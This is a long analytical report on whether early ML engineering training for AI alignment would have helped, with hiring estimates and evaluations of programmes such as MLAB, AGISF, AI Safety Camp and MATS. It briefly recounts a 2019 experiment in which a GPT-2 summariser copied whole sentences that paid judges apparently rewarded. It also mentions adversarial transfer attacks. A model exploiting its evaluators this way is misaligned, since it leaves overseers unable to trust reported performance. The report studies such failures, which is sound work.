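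Ziegler had also been at OpenAI while it was developing GPT-3, so he could learn about language models as he worked on them. Olsson left lab work for a while to work on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, but she already had experience from OpenAI and Google Brain. Someone who took a course in 2018 and then went back to building websites would have forgotten much of it by 2021. A strong software engineer could learn the newer material directly in 2021 without ever working on Atari games. For most graduates, the main advantage of starting early would have been three years of running experiments, if they got the chance.

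### Engineering skill and research judgement

Rahtz set out to become a better researcher, but he felt that his ML engineering had improved a lot and his research ability had not improved much. He thought research depended more on finding ideas that are interesting, concrete and manageable, and that summarising and criticising influential papers might have taught him more about that.

Olsson divided the work into ordinary software engineering, implementing ML, choosing research directions and proving theorems. A bootcamp like MLAB mainly teaches people to implement ML. Ziegler guessed that about three quarters of an ML researcher's work was the same as an engineer's, but much of an experiment's value depends on the remaining quarter.

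A short course can teach someone to get a language model to train properly on human feedback, but it is much harder to teach them to be suspicious of good results. In a 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts, and the people they paid to judge the results preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. However, the model copied whole sentences from the posts 71 per cent of the time. The judges had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some of them may have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

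This kind of judgement seems to take years to develop. In late 2018 Ziegler mostly implemented other people's ideas, though he made many smaller decisions, and he hoped to develop his own agenda. If he joined METR straight after Redwood, he did so about five years after he retrained, though he may well have been ready to lead earlier. On the same schedule, someone who retrained in 2018 could have led research by 2023, when people in the field were complaining about a shortage of leads, while someone who first trained at MLAB would be ready to lead in about 2027. This is the best argument for an early start, but it rests largely on the career of one very capable person.

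Ziegler also thought it was hard to learn research and AI safety at the same time, because safety had few settled methods. He mentioned Christiano, who had first done a doctorate in theoretical computer science. A bootcamp could have got people into the field sooner than a doctorate would, without making them good researchers any faster.

### Coding agents

By 2026 developers were training AI systems to do the exercise that had helped Ziegler get his job. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from Inherent Laboratories, describes 310 tasks based on 100 papers. In each task, the system must recreate a graph from a paper by running real experiments. Only the judge can see the original graph.

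Coding agents can write and run programs with little supervision, so a replication is weaker proof of an applicant's skill, because the applicant may have done little of the work. Agents probably also make it less valuable to be able to write a standard algorithm from memory. Skill at spotting silent failures may hold its value better, since an agent's program can also run without errors and learn the wrong thing. But this is a guess, and better agents may catch such failures themselves.

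Machines may take over some of the judgement as well as the engineering. Inherent Laboratories' system, Faraday, is a model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger one, with an estimated 5 trillion. The two together do better than the larger model alone, so developers can evidently train a model to direct experiments to some extent. But deciding how to recreate a given graph, as Faraday does, is a much narrower task than deciding what to study.

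This matters more for a course that starts in 2026 than for one that might have started in 2018. Graduates of the earlier course would have had several years to use their engineering skills before AI agents could do much of the work, including the period when Anthropic was short of engineers.

### What would settle the matter

The 28 people who finished OpenAI's Scholars and Fellows programmes in 2018 and 2019 could provide much better evidence on how well the skills lasted. They learned ML shortly before GPT-3. A study could compare how long each of them later took to become useful on a language-model project with how long good software engineers with no ML experience took when they joined similar projects in 2021. Early training saved a lot of time if the trainees needed two weeks and the engineers six months, but employers lost little by waiting if both groups needed about a month. The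 study would have to include trainees who left ML, and account for OpenAI having picked the scholars from hundreds of applicants.

Research judgement would need a different test. Experienced researchers could rate anonymous project proposals from people who took a course at about the same time, only some of whom had since worked on real projects. If those with project experience wrote better proposals, a 2018 course would have produced leads only to the extent that its graduates found research jobs.

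## How many places there were for trained engineers before 2022

An engineer who retrained in 2018 could gain years of experience only if someone gave them experiments to run. From 2018 to 2020, the teams doing empirical alignment work could probably have taken on five to fifteen more engineers at any one time. The number was considerably higher by 2021, when new labs were hiring.

### The size of the teams

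No organisation seems to have kept a yearly count of these jobs, so the numbers have to be worked out from staff remarks, later estimates and some arithmetic. The firmest early figure is for OpenAI's safety team, which had about six members in late 2018. The size of DeepMind's team is less certain. Jan Leike, who worked there before he moved to OpenAI, applied when the team was so small that all three of DeepMind's founders interviewed him. Asked about his colleagues on safety in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said there weren't "that many people yet". The interview came out in March 2018, but he described the human-feedback paper of mid-2017 as just released, so he was probably talking about 2017.

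The number at Google Brain depends on what counts as safety. Catherine Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that there was "really not much happening" there if AI safety means work by people who use that phrase. Her group of eight to ten people worked on adversarial examples and similar problems, and others at Google studied interpretability, privacy and fairness, which she also thought relevant. Counting her group would raise the 2018 total by about a third. The table excludes the group because many researchers with no particular interest in alignment were already doing this kind of work.

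The best count for 2019 is from December, when CFAR found 66 technical alignment researchers at five organisations. MIRI (2019) reported that a recruit due to start in February would bring its research team to 20, so it had 19 at the time. That leaves about 47 people at CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI, some of them theorists. The same report implies that MIRI had about 11 researchers at the end of 2017. A rough guess is that about 30 people did technical safety work that year, which would leave fewer than 20 outside MIRI.

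Adding up guesses for each organisation gives a total of just over 150 people in 2022: 25 at CHAI, 20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind, 15 at Anthropic, 12 at Redwood Research, and about 60 at newer nonprofits and in university groups. These guesses are reasonable but very loose, and DeepMind alone could plausibly have had anywhere from 5 to 60. The total would be about 60 using the lowest reasonable guess for every organisation and about 310 using the highest. Errors in the two directions should partly cancel, so 100 to 220 seems a more sensible range.

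| Year | People doing empirical alignment work | Extra engineers that employers could have used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 to 20 | 0 to 5 | A guess for the whole field, less MIRI and other theorists |
| 2018 | 15 to 35 | 5 to 10 | OpenAI's team, guesses for DeepMind and universities, advertised vacancies |
| 2019 | 25 to 45 | 5 to 15 | CFAR's count, less MIRI and other theorists |
| 2020 | 30 to 60 | 5 to 15 | Values between those for 2019 and 2021 |
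| 2021 | 50 to 90 | 15 to 40 | Redwood's guess of 100 for the whole field, plus hiring by new labs |
| 2022 | 100 to 220 | 20 to 60 | The sum over organisations, plus continued hiring |

The first column of figures includes scientists and doctoral students as well as engineers. The second column is closer to guesswork. Its 2018 figure is based on one or two engineers for each of the five employers in Olsson's guide whose work involved ML (OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, CHAI and Ought). The 2019 and 2020 figures are based on the assumption that demand grew roughly in line with team size. The 2021 figure is based on the assumption that Anthropic could have used between 5 and 20 more engineers and everyone else between 10 and 20. Adding the years together could count the same job more than once, since a job left unfilled in 2018 may still have been open in 2019.

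On these figures, MLAB's first class of 28 would have outnumbered the openings in any single year from 2018 to 2020. That is a serious problem for the idea of a large early course, but less of a problem for a course that took eight people a year.

The number of openings wasn't fixed, however. A team could sometimes create a job for an excellent engineer it met, and a team without engineers may not have known how useful they would be. OpenAI's safety team, for example, wanted more engineers within a few months of hiring its first, Ziegler.

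### What the labs wanted in 2018

Leike's account of DeepMind gives little support to the case for an engineering course. He told Wiblin and Harris that the field was most short of people who had a doctorate in ML, or equivalent experience, and were excited about safety, and that DeepMind would have hired more of them if it could. He said research engineers didn't strictly need a doctorate, but had to be really good at coding, understand ML and follow the research. He also thought talent was so much scarcer than money that he wouldn't worry about raising more money.

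The two engineers Wiblin and Harris interviewed later that year were more encouraging. Ziegler's team had just opened a job for a general software engineer with no ML experience. 80,000 Hours wrote in its summary of Olsson's guide that some safety teams wanted "a growing number" of software and research engineers, but that number was growing from a very low base.

Both engineers also partly agreed with Leike. Ziegler thought that people with their own research agenda were probably even harder to replace than engineers, and that his team would have room for them for a long time. Olsson added that many research teams needed people who were both technically competent and good at managing. So some of the complaints about a shortage of research leads and managers that were common by 2023 had already been made in 2018, when the teams were much smaller.

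It would help to hear from engineers these teams rejected. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind seems to have published how many people applied to its safety team or why it turned applicants down. The most candid account of rejection from these years comes from a recruiter at the organisation that wanted the most engineers.

### MIRI's plan to hire engineers

At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire around ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). If it succeeded, it expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It didn't expect to run out of important work for good people. MIRI called the plan "grow big and grow fast", and explained in its review of 2018 that its new research needed skills that were much easier to hire for than those its old research needed.

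MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) made a public case for software engineers to join. That November Buck Shlegeris, who was recruiting for MIRI, wrote that it wanted as many engineers as possible. It would have hired dozens, but he expected to hire about ten over the next year. Someone later commented that only two new engineers seemed to have joined. Shlegeris replied that about five had, some of whom MIRI had yet to announce, and that his estimate had been off by a factor of two.

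He gave several reasons. He had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability, because small differences in competence made a large difference in output in its work. Much of that work involved abstract computer science and heavy use of Haskell, a programming language whose advanced features help people who understand them well and slow down everyone else. MIRI also had few managers, so its engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on. Finally, it had become more cautious about offering permanent jobs before an internship or trial, so hiring lagged behind recruiting.

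MIRI came closer to its original goal of ten new research staff in two years. By late 2019 its research staff had grown by eight, and a ninth recruit was on the way. Shlegeris's forecast of ten engineers in a single year was much more ambitious, so it's a bit harsh to treat the whole effort as a failure.

MIRI had money, work to hand out and a steady supply of programmers from its workshops, but it hired only about half as many engineers as its recruiter expected. An organisation can sincerely say it wants dozens of engineers but have only a few places that a typical good engineer could fill. Anyone who planned a course in 2018 based on such statements would have badly overestimated the number of jobs.

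MIRI's hiring is weak evidence of demand for ML engineers, because most of what it wanted had little to do with training neural networks. Shlegeris advised would-be applicants to learn Haskell and some dependent type theory, a branch of logic that lets programmers state and check precise claims about their code, though he also hired people who knew no Haskell. A graduate of a deep RL course would have had no obvious advantage at MIRI over any other strong programmer.

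### Supervision

One of Shlegeris's reasons, limited management capacity, applies well beyond MIRI. He thought that with more of it, MIRI could plausibly have hired engineers who were great in many ways but lacked some specific strengths it needed at the time. These people were available and MIRI could have paid them, but it had nobody to direct their work.

OpenAI's safety team may have had a milder form of the same problem. Shlegeris later planned for three engineers per researcher at Redwood. At that ratio, OpenAI's five or so safety researchers could have used about fifteen engineers, but the team advertised for one, and nothing suggests that it wanted fifteen. A researcher working more or less alone on an idea can hand some coding to an engineer, but would have to spend much of the week managing three engineers to keep them busy.

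Working without a supervisor was possible but not very promising. Leike had noticed that people who try to become independent safety researchers early on tend not to be very successful, and he recommended taking an established route first, such as a doctorate. He was talking mainly about researchers, but an engineer without a supervisor may be even worse off, because someone else usually decides which experiments an engineer should build.

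Good supervision also prepares engineers to supervise others. Olsson's manager and other colleagues at Google Brain helped her with her own project, and she hoped to become a manager herself. If a course had sent many engineers to a few overworked researchers, fewer of the engineers might have had this kind of help.

### Models and computing power

Outsiders had fairly good access to language models in 2019, though the models were weak. In late 2018, Google had released BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version because it worried about misuse. It released larger versions over the year and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

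Access got worse with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI never published the model. From June 2020 it let selected users send text to GPT-3 over the internet and receive a continuation, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. An outsider with access could study how GPT-3 behaved but couldn't look inside it, which ruled out most interpretability work. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had met online, published an open model with 6 billion parameters in June 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Both were much smaller than GPT-3 but large enough to make many new experiments possible.

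An outsider could still have done plenty in 2019 without any of these models. Leike had described a weakness in the human-feedback experiments of 2017. If people stopped giving feedback while the agent was still learning, the agent began to behave in ways that the reward predictor had not been trained on, and the predictor kept scoring that behaviour with complete confidence. Wiblin asked whether the system could learn to detect unfamiliar behaviour. Leike said that his team hadn't tried any method for doing this and that it might be worth trying. Someone like Matthew Rahtz, who had already rebuilt those experiments in his spare time, could have tested the idea.

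Outsiders could also research attacks on neural networks. Without seeing the target's parameters, an attacker can train a second network on the same data, find small changes to an image that fool it, and then use the same changes on the target. Leike was surprised by how often this worked, even against deep RL agents trained with a different algorithm. Olsson thought a research engineer who knew TensorFlow and could read the papers could start contributing to this field right away.

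Other experiments needed even fewer resources. AI Safety Camp teams were already testing side effects in small grid worlds. An engineer could have trained the same deep RL algorithm from ten random starting points and looked for ways to make the results more consistent, a problem Leike also wanted solved. Ought was testing the idea behind amplification on people, which required no neural network.

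OpenAI also published code for its 2019 work on training GPT-2 from human preferences. In principle, an outsider could have continued that research with a small version of the model, but they would have had to pay people for thousands of judgements and find suitable hardware. An individual or a small nonprofit could not have trained anything on the scale of GPT-3.

Models and computing power therefore limited which experiments people could run more than how many people could run them. Twenty engineers could have kept busy in 2019 on cheap experiments with small networks. It's less clear how much they would have learned, or whether a lab hiring for language-model work in 2021 would have valued that work, although the debugging experience would have been useful. They would also have needed salaries and help choosing good questions, which were harder to arrange than models and computing power.

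### Places that newcomers could have created

The table covers only the employers that existed in each year, but trained people can start new ones. In 2022, organisations less than about two years old employed around 70 of the roughly 280 technical safety researchers, including theorists. Anthropic and Redwood employed more than a third of those 70. If a few graduates of a 2018 course had founded a similar organisation in 2019 or 2020, they could have doubled the number of openings for engineers.

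A bootcamp alone probably wouldn't have prepared anyone to start a new group. The founders of the new groups were mostly experienced researchers. Amodei and Christiano, for example, had both worked on safety at OpenAI for years before they left to start Anthropic and ARC. Someone who finished a course in 2018 might have been ready to found a lab by 2021, but only after two or three years on a team like theirs. Those teams had so few openings that there would have been few extra founders.

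EleutherAI is the best counterexample. Instead of waiting for a lab to hire them, its members began as volunteers on a chat server in 2020, used donated computing time, and within a year had published models that many other people could use. A cohort of good engineers who knew each other from a course might have done something similar in 2019, but EleutherAI's members had GPT-3 to imitate, and the earlier group would have had a much less obvious project.

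A course could also have created a few places by keeping its best graduates on as teachers, or by giving them a year's salary to run experiments together. The money for this probably existed, but the organisers would then have been running a small research lab and would have needed someone to lead the research.

### Jobs and fellowships up to 2026

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, at roughly 70 organisations, up from about 300 people in 2022. Some of the increase comes from more thorough counting, and both figures leave out many people in universities and companies who do safety work under another name.

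Training has grown much faster. More than 20 research fellowships have opened in the past few years, and between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows are likely to finish one in 2026. If technical jobs keep growing by about a quarter a year, there will be some 150 new ones, or one for every 13 to 17 fellows. The real odds are better because some people do more than one fellowship, others return to their degrees, and existing staff leave jobs that need filling. Still, the field now trains far more junior researchers than it can employ, roughly as sceptics of a large 2018 course would have predicted for that course.

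The main obstacle is again a lack of senior people. Hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. As a result, even an organisation with money to spend hires only people who need very little supervision. Because a bad hire would use up scarce attention, employers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague who has. Some of the larger organisations were exceptions, because they could have supervised more people but had internal limits on headcount.

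There is still demand for engineers, but mostly for experienced ones rather than new bootcamp graduates. Rohin Shah told Wiblin that his safety team at Google DeepMind was now limited by implementation rather than ideas, because it is hard to add a safety feature to Gemini, Google's main AI model, without disrupting something else. The team therefore needs more software engineering relative to ML research than it used to. According to MATS, the leading AI companies mostly fill such jobs with their existing engineers, who already know the company's code. Employers also told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it.

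### Whether early trainees would now be mentors

Someone who began alignment work in 2018 would have eight years' experience by now and could mentor several other people. This is perhaps the most attractive feature of an early course. If ten extra engineers had found places by 2020, and three of them now supervised four juniors each, there would be twelve more places for juniors, about 8 per cent of the 150 new jobs. That would be a useful contribution from a small course, though it wouldn't come close to ending the shortage.

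The figure of three in ten is only an illustration and could easily be too high. The people MATS interviewed wanted research taste as well as long experience. Research taste is the ability to pick promising directions and judge how much to take on, and MATS called it perhaps the most elusive skill to teach. Some excellent engineers never develop it, and others have it but would rather do their own research than manage.

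An early programme aimed at future researchers might have produced more mentors per person than one aimed at engineers. In 2018 Leike advised getting a doctorate or something equivalent, and CHAI's interns were already getting research experience under close supervision. But those programmes depended on the same few senior people. An engineering course would have taken less of their time while it ran, but more once its graduates started work.

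The number of early openings also limits how many mentors any course could have produced. An engineer who finished in 2018, found no place and went back to ordinary software work would not be a mentor today. They might have been among the first people Anthropic hired in 2021, but they would then have about five years' experience instead of eight, the same as many of the strong engineers Anthropic hired that year without any such course.

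### Records that could narrow the range

Hiring records from OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and Ought could replace much of this guesswork. The useful records would show how long each engineering job on a safety team stayed open between 2018 and 2021, how many candidates reached the final interview, and why the team turned them down. If most of them failed because their ML was weak, a course would have filled some of those jobs. If managers turned down people they thought were good enough because nobody had time to supervise them, a course would mainly have increased the number of qualified applicants the teams couldn't take on.

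An easier check would be to find out how long OpenAI took to fill the software engineering job that Ziegler mentioned in 2018, and who got it. One could also ask the people who led these teams what they would have done in 2019 with three more competent engineers. Their memories will have faded, but a lead who can name experiments that were delayed for lack of engineers would provide better evidence than one who only remembers wanting more staff.

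## How many trainees enter alignment work, and how many would have come anyway

Training programmes often report that a third or more of their participants went on to work on AI safety, but far fewer seem to have entered the field because of the programme. The few estimates of this smaller group range from roughly 2 to 10 per cent of participants. All of them depend on someone's judgement of what would have happened otherwise, and none covers an engineering course.

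### What MLAB's participants did next

Redwood Research hired three of the 28 participants in the first MLAB in January 2022 and made an offer to a fourth, who took a job outside alignment. It therefore made offers to one in seven participants, but about two thirds of them were students who couldn't start a job straight away. If all four offers went to the nine or so others, Redwood made offers to nearly half of the people who were free to work.

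Redwood also hired three of the teaching assistants. They had presumably learned most of the material elsewhere, so little of their skill came from the course, though it let Redwood watch them work for three weeks. The course was partly a long job interview for the participants too, and Redwood might have hired the same people after an ordinary trial.

At least one other employer found staff this way. In spring 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, had three employees and two people on trial who had come through Redwood's programmes and recruiting. Redwood was its largest single source of hires. But the count combined MLAB with REMIX, Redwood's later interpretability programme, and with people who had applied to Redwood or worked there. The person who gave the count also disclosed being a friend of Redwood's staff.

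Redwood's research team shrank from about 15 people at its largest to about ten by March 2023, after several rounds of layoffs and departures. It is unclear whether the MLAB participants it had hired were among those who left. Redwood said by May 2022 that several participants were working full time on alignment, but it doesn't appear to have published a later count covering all 28.

One summer participant said they got a moderate amount out of MLAB and would have got much more a year or two earlier. This directly supports earlier training, though it comes from only one person. They also seem to have learned much of the material elsewhere in the meantime, so an earlier course would probably have helped them sooner rather than brought them into alignment work from outside.

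ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps on machine learning and AI safety, has a longer record. Its founder wrote in *Best practices already exist* that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, and told readers to discount the figure because it came from him. Even discounted, the figure suggests that a fair number of bootcamp graduates can find safety work when the field is large enough. It doesn't show how many would have found it without a bootcamp.

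### The 2022 reading course

The organisers of AGISF made a more serious attempt to separate the people they had brought into the field from those who would have entered it anyway. They offered 342 people places on the 2022 course and judged from the applications that 18 (5 per cent) already worked on AI safety. Two years later they searched for each person online, sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 (36 per cent) were working on it more or less full time.

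Of the 105 people who made up the increase, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or hadn't made plans. After comparing their applications with their later careers and survey answers, the organisers believed that most of the 20 would not otherwise have been in the field. That is at most 6 per cent of the people offered places.

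The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in all. If 15 of the 20 were additional, the course cost around £10,000 for each of them, which also covers any help it gave the other 85. This is cheap compared with an engineer's annual salary, but the 20 people weren't necessarily engineers. The organisers counted any work motivated by AI safety, which could include policy or running programmes.

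Looking everyone up meant the count included people who might have ignored a survey. However, the organisers didn't reliably know who had attended in 2022, so they counted everyone with an offer, including people who may have come to one session or none. The release of ChatGPT also made AI safety far better known between 2022 and 2024, which might have led some of the 20 to change their plans.

The organisers could have checked this by following up the roughly 108 applicants, out of about 450, to whom they made no offer. If, say, 4 per cent of those with no prior interest in a safety career had entered the field anyway, the organisers could have estimated much more easily how many of the 20 owed their careers to the course.

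### AI Safety Camp's outside assessment

AI Safety Camp paid the consultancy Arb Research to estimate how many new researchers the camp had produced. In the resulting *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin focused on the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three were held online, long enough ago for participants to have published something.

Of 101 participants, 21 published work on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project and its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of participants, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

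The survey results were much harder to use because only 24 of the 249 people who could have answered did. Four of the 24, or about 17 per cent, thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't answer, the share falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6 per cent. Holton estimated, with 70 per cent confidence, that the share would be 5 to 10 per cent for a future camp run in the same way.

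Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose path had changed, and was surprised to find several clear cases, including Fabien Roger, who went on to work at Redwood. The camp commissioned the work, and Arb Research's two directors were both camp alumni, so some readers may discount the result. Holton had no such connection, though, and the published range includes estimates unfavorable to the camp. His method is also biased against engineers, who may build other people's experiments for years without publishing much under their own names.

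The early camps may have changed fewer people's minds than the online ones, because applicants in 2018 had often already decided that AI risk mattered. That is partly why the first camp could accept about four in five of them. A course in the same year would have drawn on a similar group, so it would have had fewer people to persuade, though its participants might have been easier to place in alignment work.

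| Programme | People counted | In AI safety afterwards | Plausibly additional | Basis for the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRCS workshops, 2018–19 | about 250 | 12 | up to 9 | CFAR's own judgement |
| AI Safety Camp, fourth to sixth camps | 101 | 21 with a first publication | 8 | Publications and past experience |
| AGISF, 2022 | 342 | 123 | up to 20 | Career plans, later careers and a survey |
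| MATS, 2021–23 | 72 of about 157 | 56 | no estimate | None |
| MLAB, January 2022 | 28 | at least 3 | no estimate | None |

The first three rows give about 4, 8 and 6 per cent. Their similarity is limited evidence that they are accurate, because each organisation counted something slightly different and had to guess how many people would have entered alignment work anyway. An engineering bootcamp could do better because it teaches a skill that employers want, or worse because strong programmers interested in alignment can often teach themselves.

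### MATS and the alumni who didn't answer

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Another 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research, bringing the total to 78 per cent. One respondent (1.4 per cent) was working on capabilities.

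The missing 54 per cent could change these figures a great deal. If *r* is the response rate, *a* the share of respondents in alignment work and *b* the share of non-respondents, the true share is

*r a* + (1 − *r*) *b*.

With the survey's numbers, this comes to 0.36 + 0.54*b*. The share would be about 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents were in the field, 63 per cent if half were, and 90 per cent if all were. The real figure probably lies well inside this range. People who left the field had less reason to fill in a survey about it, but some busy researchers will have ignored it too.

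The share of alumni in capabilities work is even more sensitive to one or two people, because the numbers are so small. MATS first reported 7 per cent, then removed two people who hadn't finished the programme in the period covered. Of the three alumni who remained, two had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Including them would roughly triple the share, to 3 in 74, or 4.1 per cent, but MATS thought this would mislead because other late replies were missing too.

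Of the alumni who answered questions about what would have happened without the programme, 78 per cent said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This result is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers. The most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong. Thirty per cent of alumni would have taken part without pay. They may have been so keen that they would have got into alignment anyway, or they may have badly wanted a mentor and been unable to find one elsewhere.

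Not all MATS alumni thought the programme had improved their engineering. One former ML engineer said they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, which had harder technical problems. Another said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. These remarks fit a programme that trained researchers, and they are a reason not to use its placement rate to predict a bootcamp's.

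In late 2025, 123 people answered another alumni survey. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A better CV or reference helps the person who has it, but it adds a researcher to the field only if the employer would otherwise have hired nobody, or somebody worse.

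### Several programmes, one researcher

Many people in the field have passed through more than one programme, and each can count them as a success. One commenter on the camp's assessment had left a job, spent four months on a camp project while taking AGISF, and then gone through two rounds of MATS. Adding up the three programmes' alumni would count this person at least three times.

Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, joined a weekly discussion group as a first-year student at Harvard, according to the interviews in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. He later went to a workshop, took part in REMIX and spent a summer at Redwood. Wu gave much of the credit to fellow students who believed in him and kept telling him to apply for things. REMIX may well have been necessary for him to enter alignment work, but he might never have applied without those students.

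The same essay includes results from a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four main influences on their careers without prompting. A university group appeared on 82 lists, MLAB or REMIX on seven, MATS on six and AGISF's online course on five.

Those numbers are low for the engineering courses because the courses were small. The two MLABs and REMIX had perhaps 100 participants in total, while AGISF offered places to more than 500 people in 2021 and 2022. Per participant, Redwood's programmes did several times better than AGISF. But Open Philanthropy worked closely with Redwood and found its respondents in an ad hoc way, so it may have reached an unusually large share of Redwood's alumni. It also surveyed only people who were already in the field or close to it, which leaves out everyone who took a course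 and ended up elsewhere.

### When a hire adds somebody to the field

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to the field audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, ARENA and BlueDot Impact, which now runs the successor to AGISF. None had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. None had decided before a cohort started how it would measure success. MLAB wasn't among the 17, but Redwood hasn't published anything of the kind for it either.

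The auditor proposed counting a hire as additional only if the trainee would not otherwise have got the job and the employer would not otherwise have found somebody equally good. If either condition fails, the programme has moved a person around without making the field larger.

Redwood's three hires from MLAB show how hard it is to apply the tests. Redwood wanted people who were already strong programmers and interested in alignment, so some of the three might have applied for a job there anyway. The jobs might otherwise have stayed empty for a while, since Redwood had said in 2021 that good people were hard to hire. But some of the hundreds of applicants it turned away from the course might have done the jobs just as well.

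Participants rarely know who came second for their job, so they can't say whom the employer would have hired instead. The auditor found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to answering this. It noted 15 cases in which it had suggested a candidate and the employer hired someone they "weren't otherwise exploring". Even these cases don't show that the person the employer would have found instead was any worse.

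The answer will often depend on how many mentors are available. If a lab can supervise only two juniors, a third good candidate gives it more choice but doesn't add a researcher. Programmes can still save such a lab the work of finding and testing people, which the auditor accepted as a real benefit when a reader raised it. That benefit is smaller than gaining a researcher, and one would measure it in hours of recruiters' time.

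### Accepted applicants and near misses

The auditor recommended comparing applicants who just got into a programme with those who just missed. Most programmes score their applicants, and someone slightly above the cut-off is probably much like someone slightly below it. If the first group does noticeably better afterwards, the programme is the likeliest reason. The usual name for this is a regression discontinuity design. With *s* for an applicant's score, *c* for the cut-off and *Y* for the outcome, it estimates the jump at the cut-off,

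*E*[*Y* | *s* just above *c*] − *E*[*Y* | *s* just below *c*].

The suggested outcome was whether a person worked full time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. This information is usually available from public profiles, so the results wouldn't depend on who answers a survey. The study would need either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using their scores.

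The design makes sense only if scores near the cut-off don't separate people very well, and some evidence suggests they don't. A senior researcher's early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers differed from later ones by an average of only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but the differences had a standard deviation of 1.37, so individual ratings were often wrong by a point or more. The two people who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

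Small cohorts are a bigger problem. If 20 per cent of near misses end up in safety work, a simple comparison needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise to 30 per cent takes nearly 300 in each group. With 28 in each group, as at MLAB, the share would have to rise to more than half for the comparison to have the same chance of detecting it. A discontinuity design needs more people still, which is why the auditor wanted programmes to pool their data.

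How a programme selects people also affects which applicants to compare when estimating how many would have entered alignment work anyway. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and MATS gave applicants for empirical work a combined score for research skill, technical execution and soft skills. About 600 people reached the last stage, where mentors ranked those who had applied to work with them, and about 120 got offers. The score has a clear cut-off, but most people just above it didn't get in, so it would be better to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first on that mentor's waiting list.

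Rejection itself can distort the result. Some near misses get discouraged and give up, which makes the programme look more effective than it was. Others get into a different programme a few months later, which makes the original programme look less effective. Because so many research fellowships are now open, the second problem is probably much worse than it would have been in 2018.

One person who selects applicants for ML4Good objected that those who narrowly miss a place are the wrong people to study. ML4Good runs its courses mainly for the two or three best participants, who often go on to achieve more than all the others combined, and nobody just below the cut-off is comparable with them. In response to a similar objection, the auditor said that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cut-off.

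That is plausible in general, but Marius Hobbhahn's case does not fit it well. He was already doing AI safety research on a grant before he came to MATS in early 2023, so a study of who enters the field would rightly not count him as additional. Yet he says that Apollo Research, which he then founded, would not exist without the programme. Comparing admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed admission would not capture this kind of effect, which might be worth more than all the other effects.

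### MATS's reply that it aims for speed

MATS replied to the audit that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it never aimed to recruit only people who would not have entered the field otherwise. It deliberately accepts the strongest applicants. It also argued that these applicants must lack better options, because MATS offers less pay and prestige than a permanent job at a leading safety organisation.

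This reply is partly fair, because extra years of work are valuable in themselves. But the argument about better options shows only that these people didn't have a better job at the time, and some might have got one three months later. In the 2024 survey, a minority of alumni reported useful gains: 10 per cent said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months.

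Speed is also easier to measure than MATS's reply might suggest. The auditor suggested comparing how long accepted and narrowly rejected applicants took to get their first safety job. This comparison would especially suit a study of early engineering training, because so much of the case for starting in 2018 depends on time gained.

MATS was more reluctant to run a randomised trial, which another reader had suggested. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own scholars, and it feared they would leave if they had to accept people picked at random. It also thought AI was advancing too quickly to use a cohort for an experiment whose results would take 6 to 18 months. These are good reasons not to randomise, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect the mentors.

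Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail but hasn't published the evaluations, so funders may know more than the public does. Since the audit, ML4Good has published an impact assessment with a response rate, a cost per outcome and an attempt to adjust for alumni who didn't reply. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good plans to include one for its next cohort.

### Trainees who went into capabilities work

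OpenAI's Fellows programme is the clearest example of early training that supplied people to a leading AI company. Sam McCandlish, from the first class, helped establish the scaling laws that predict how language models improve with more parameters, data and computing power, and later co-founded Anthropic. Karl Cobbe, from the same class, worked on training models to solve maths problems.

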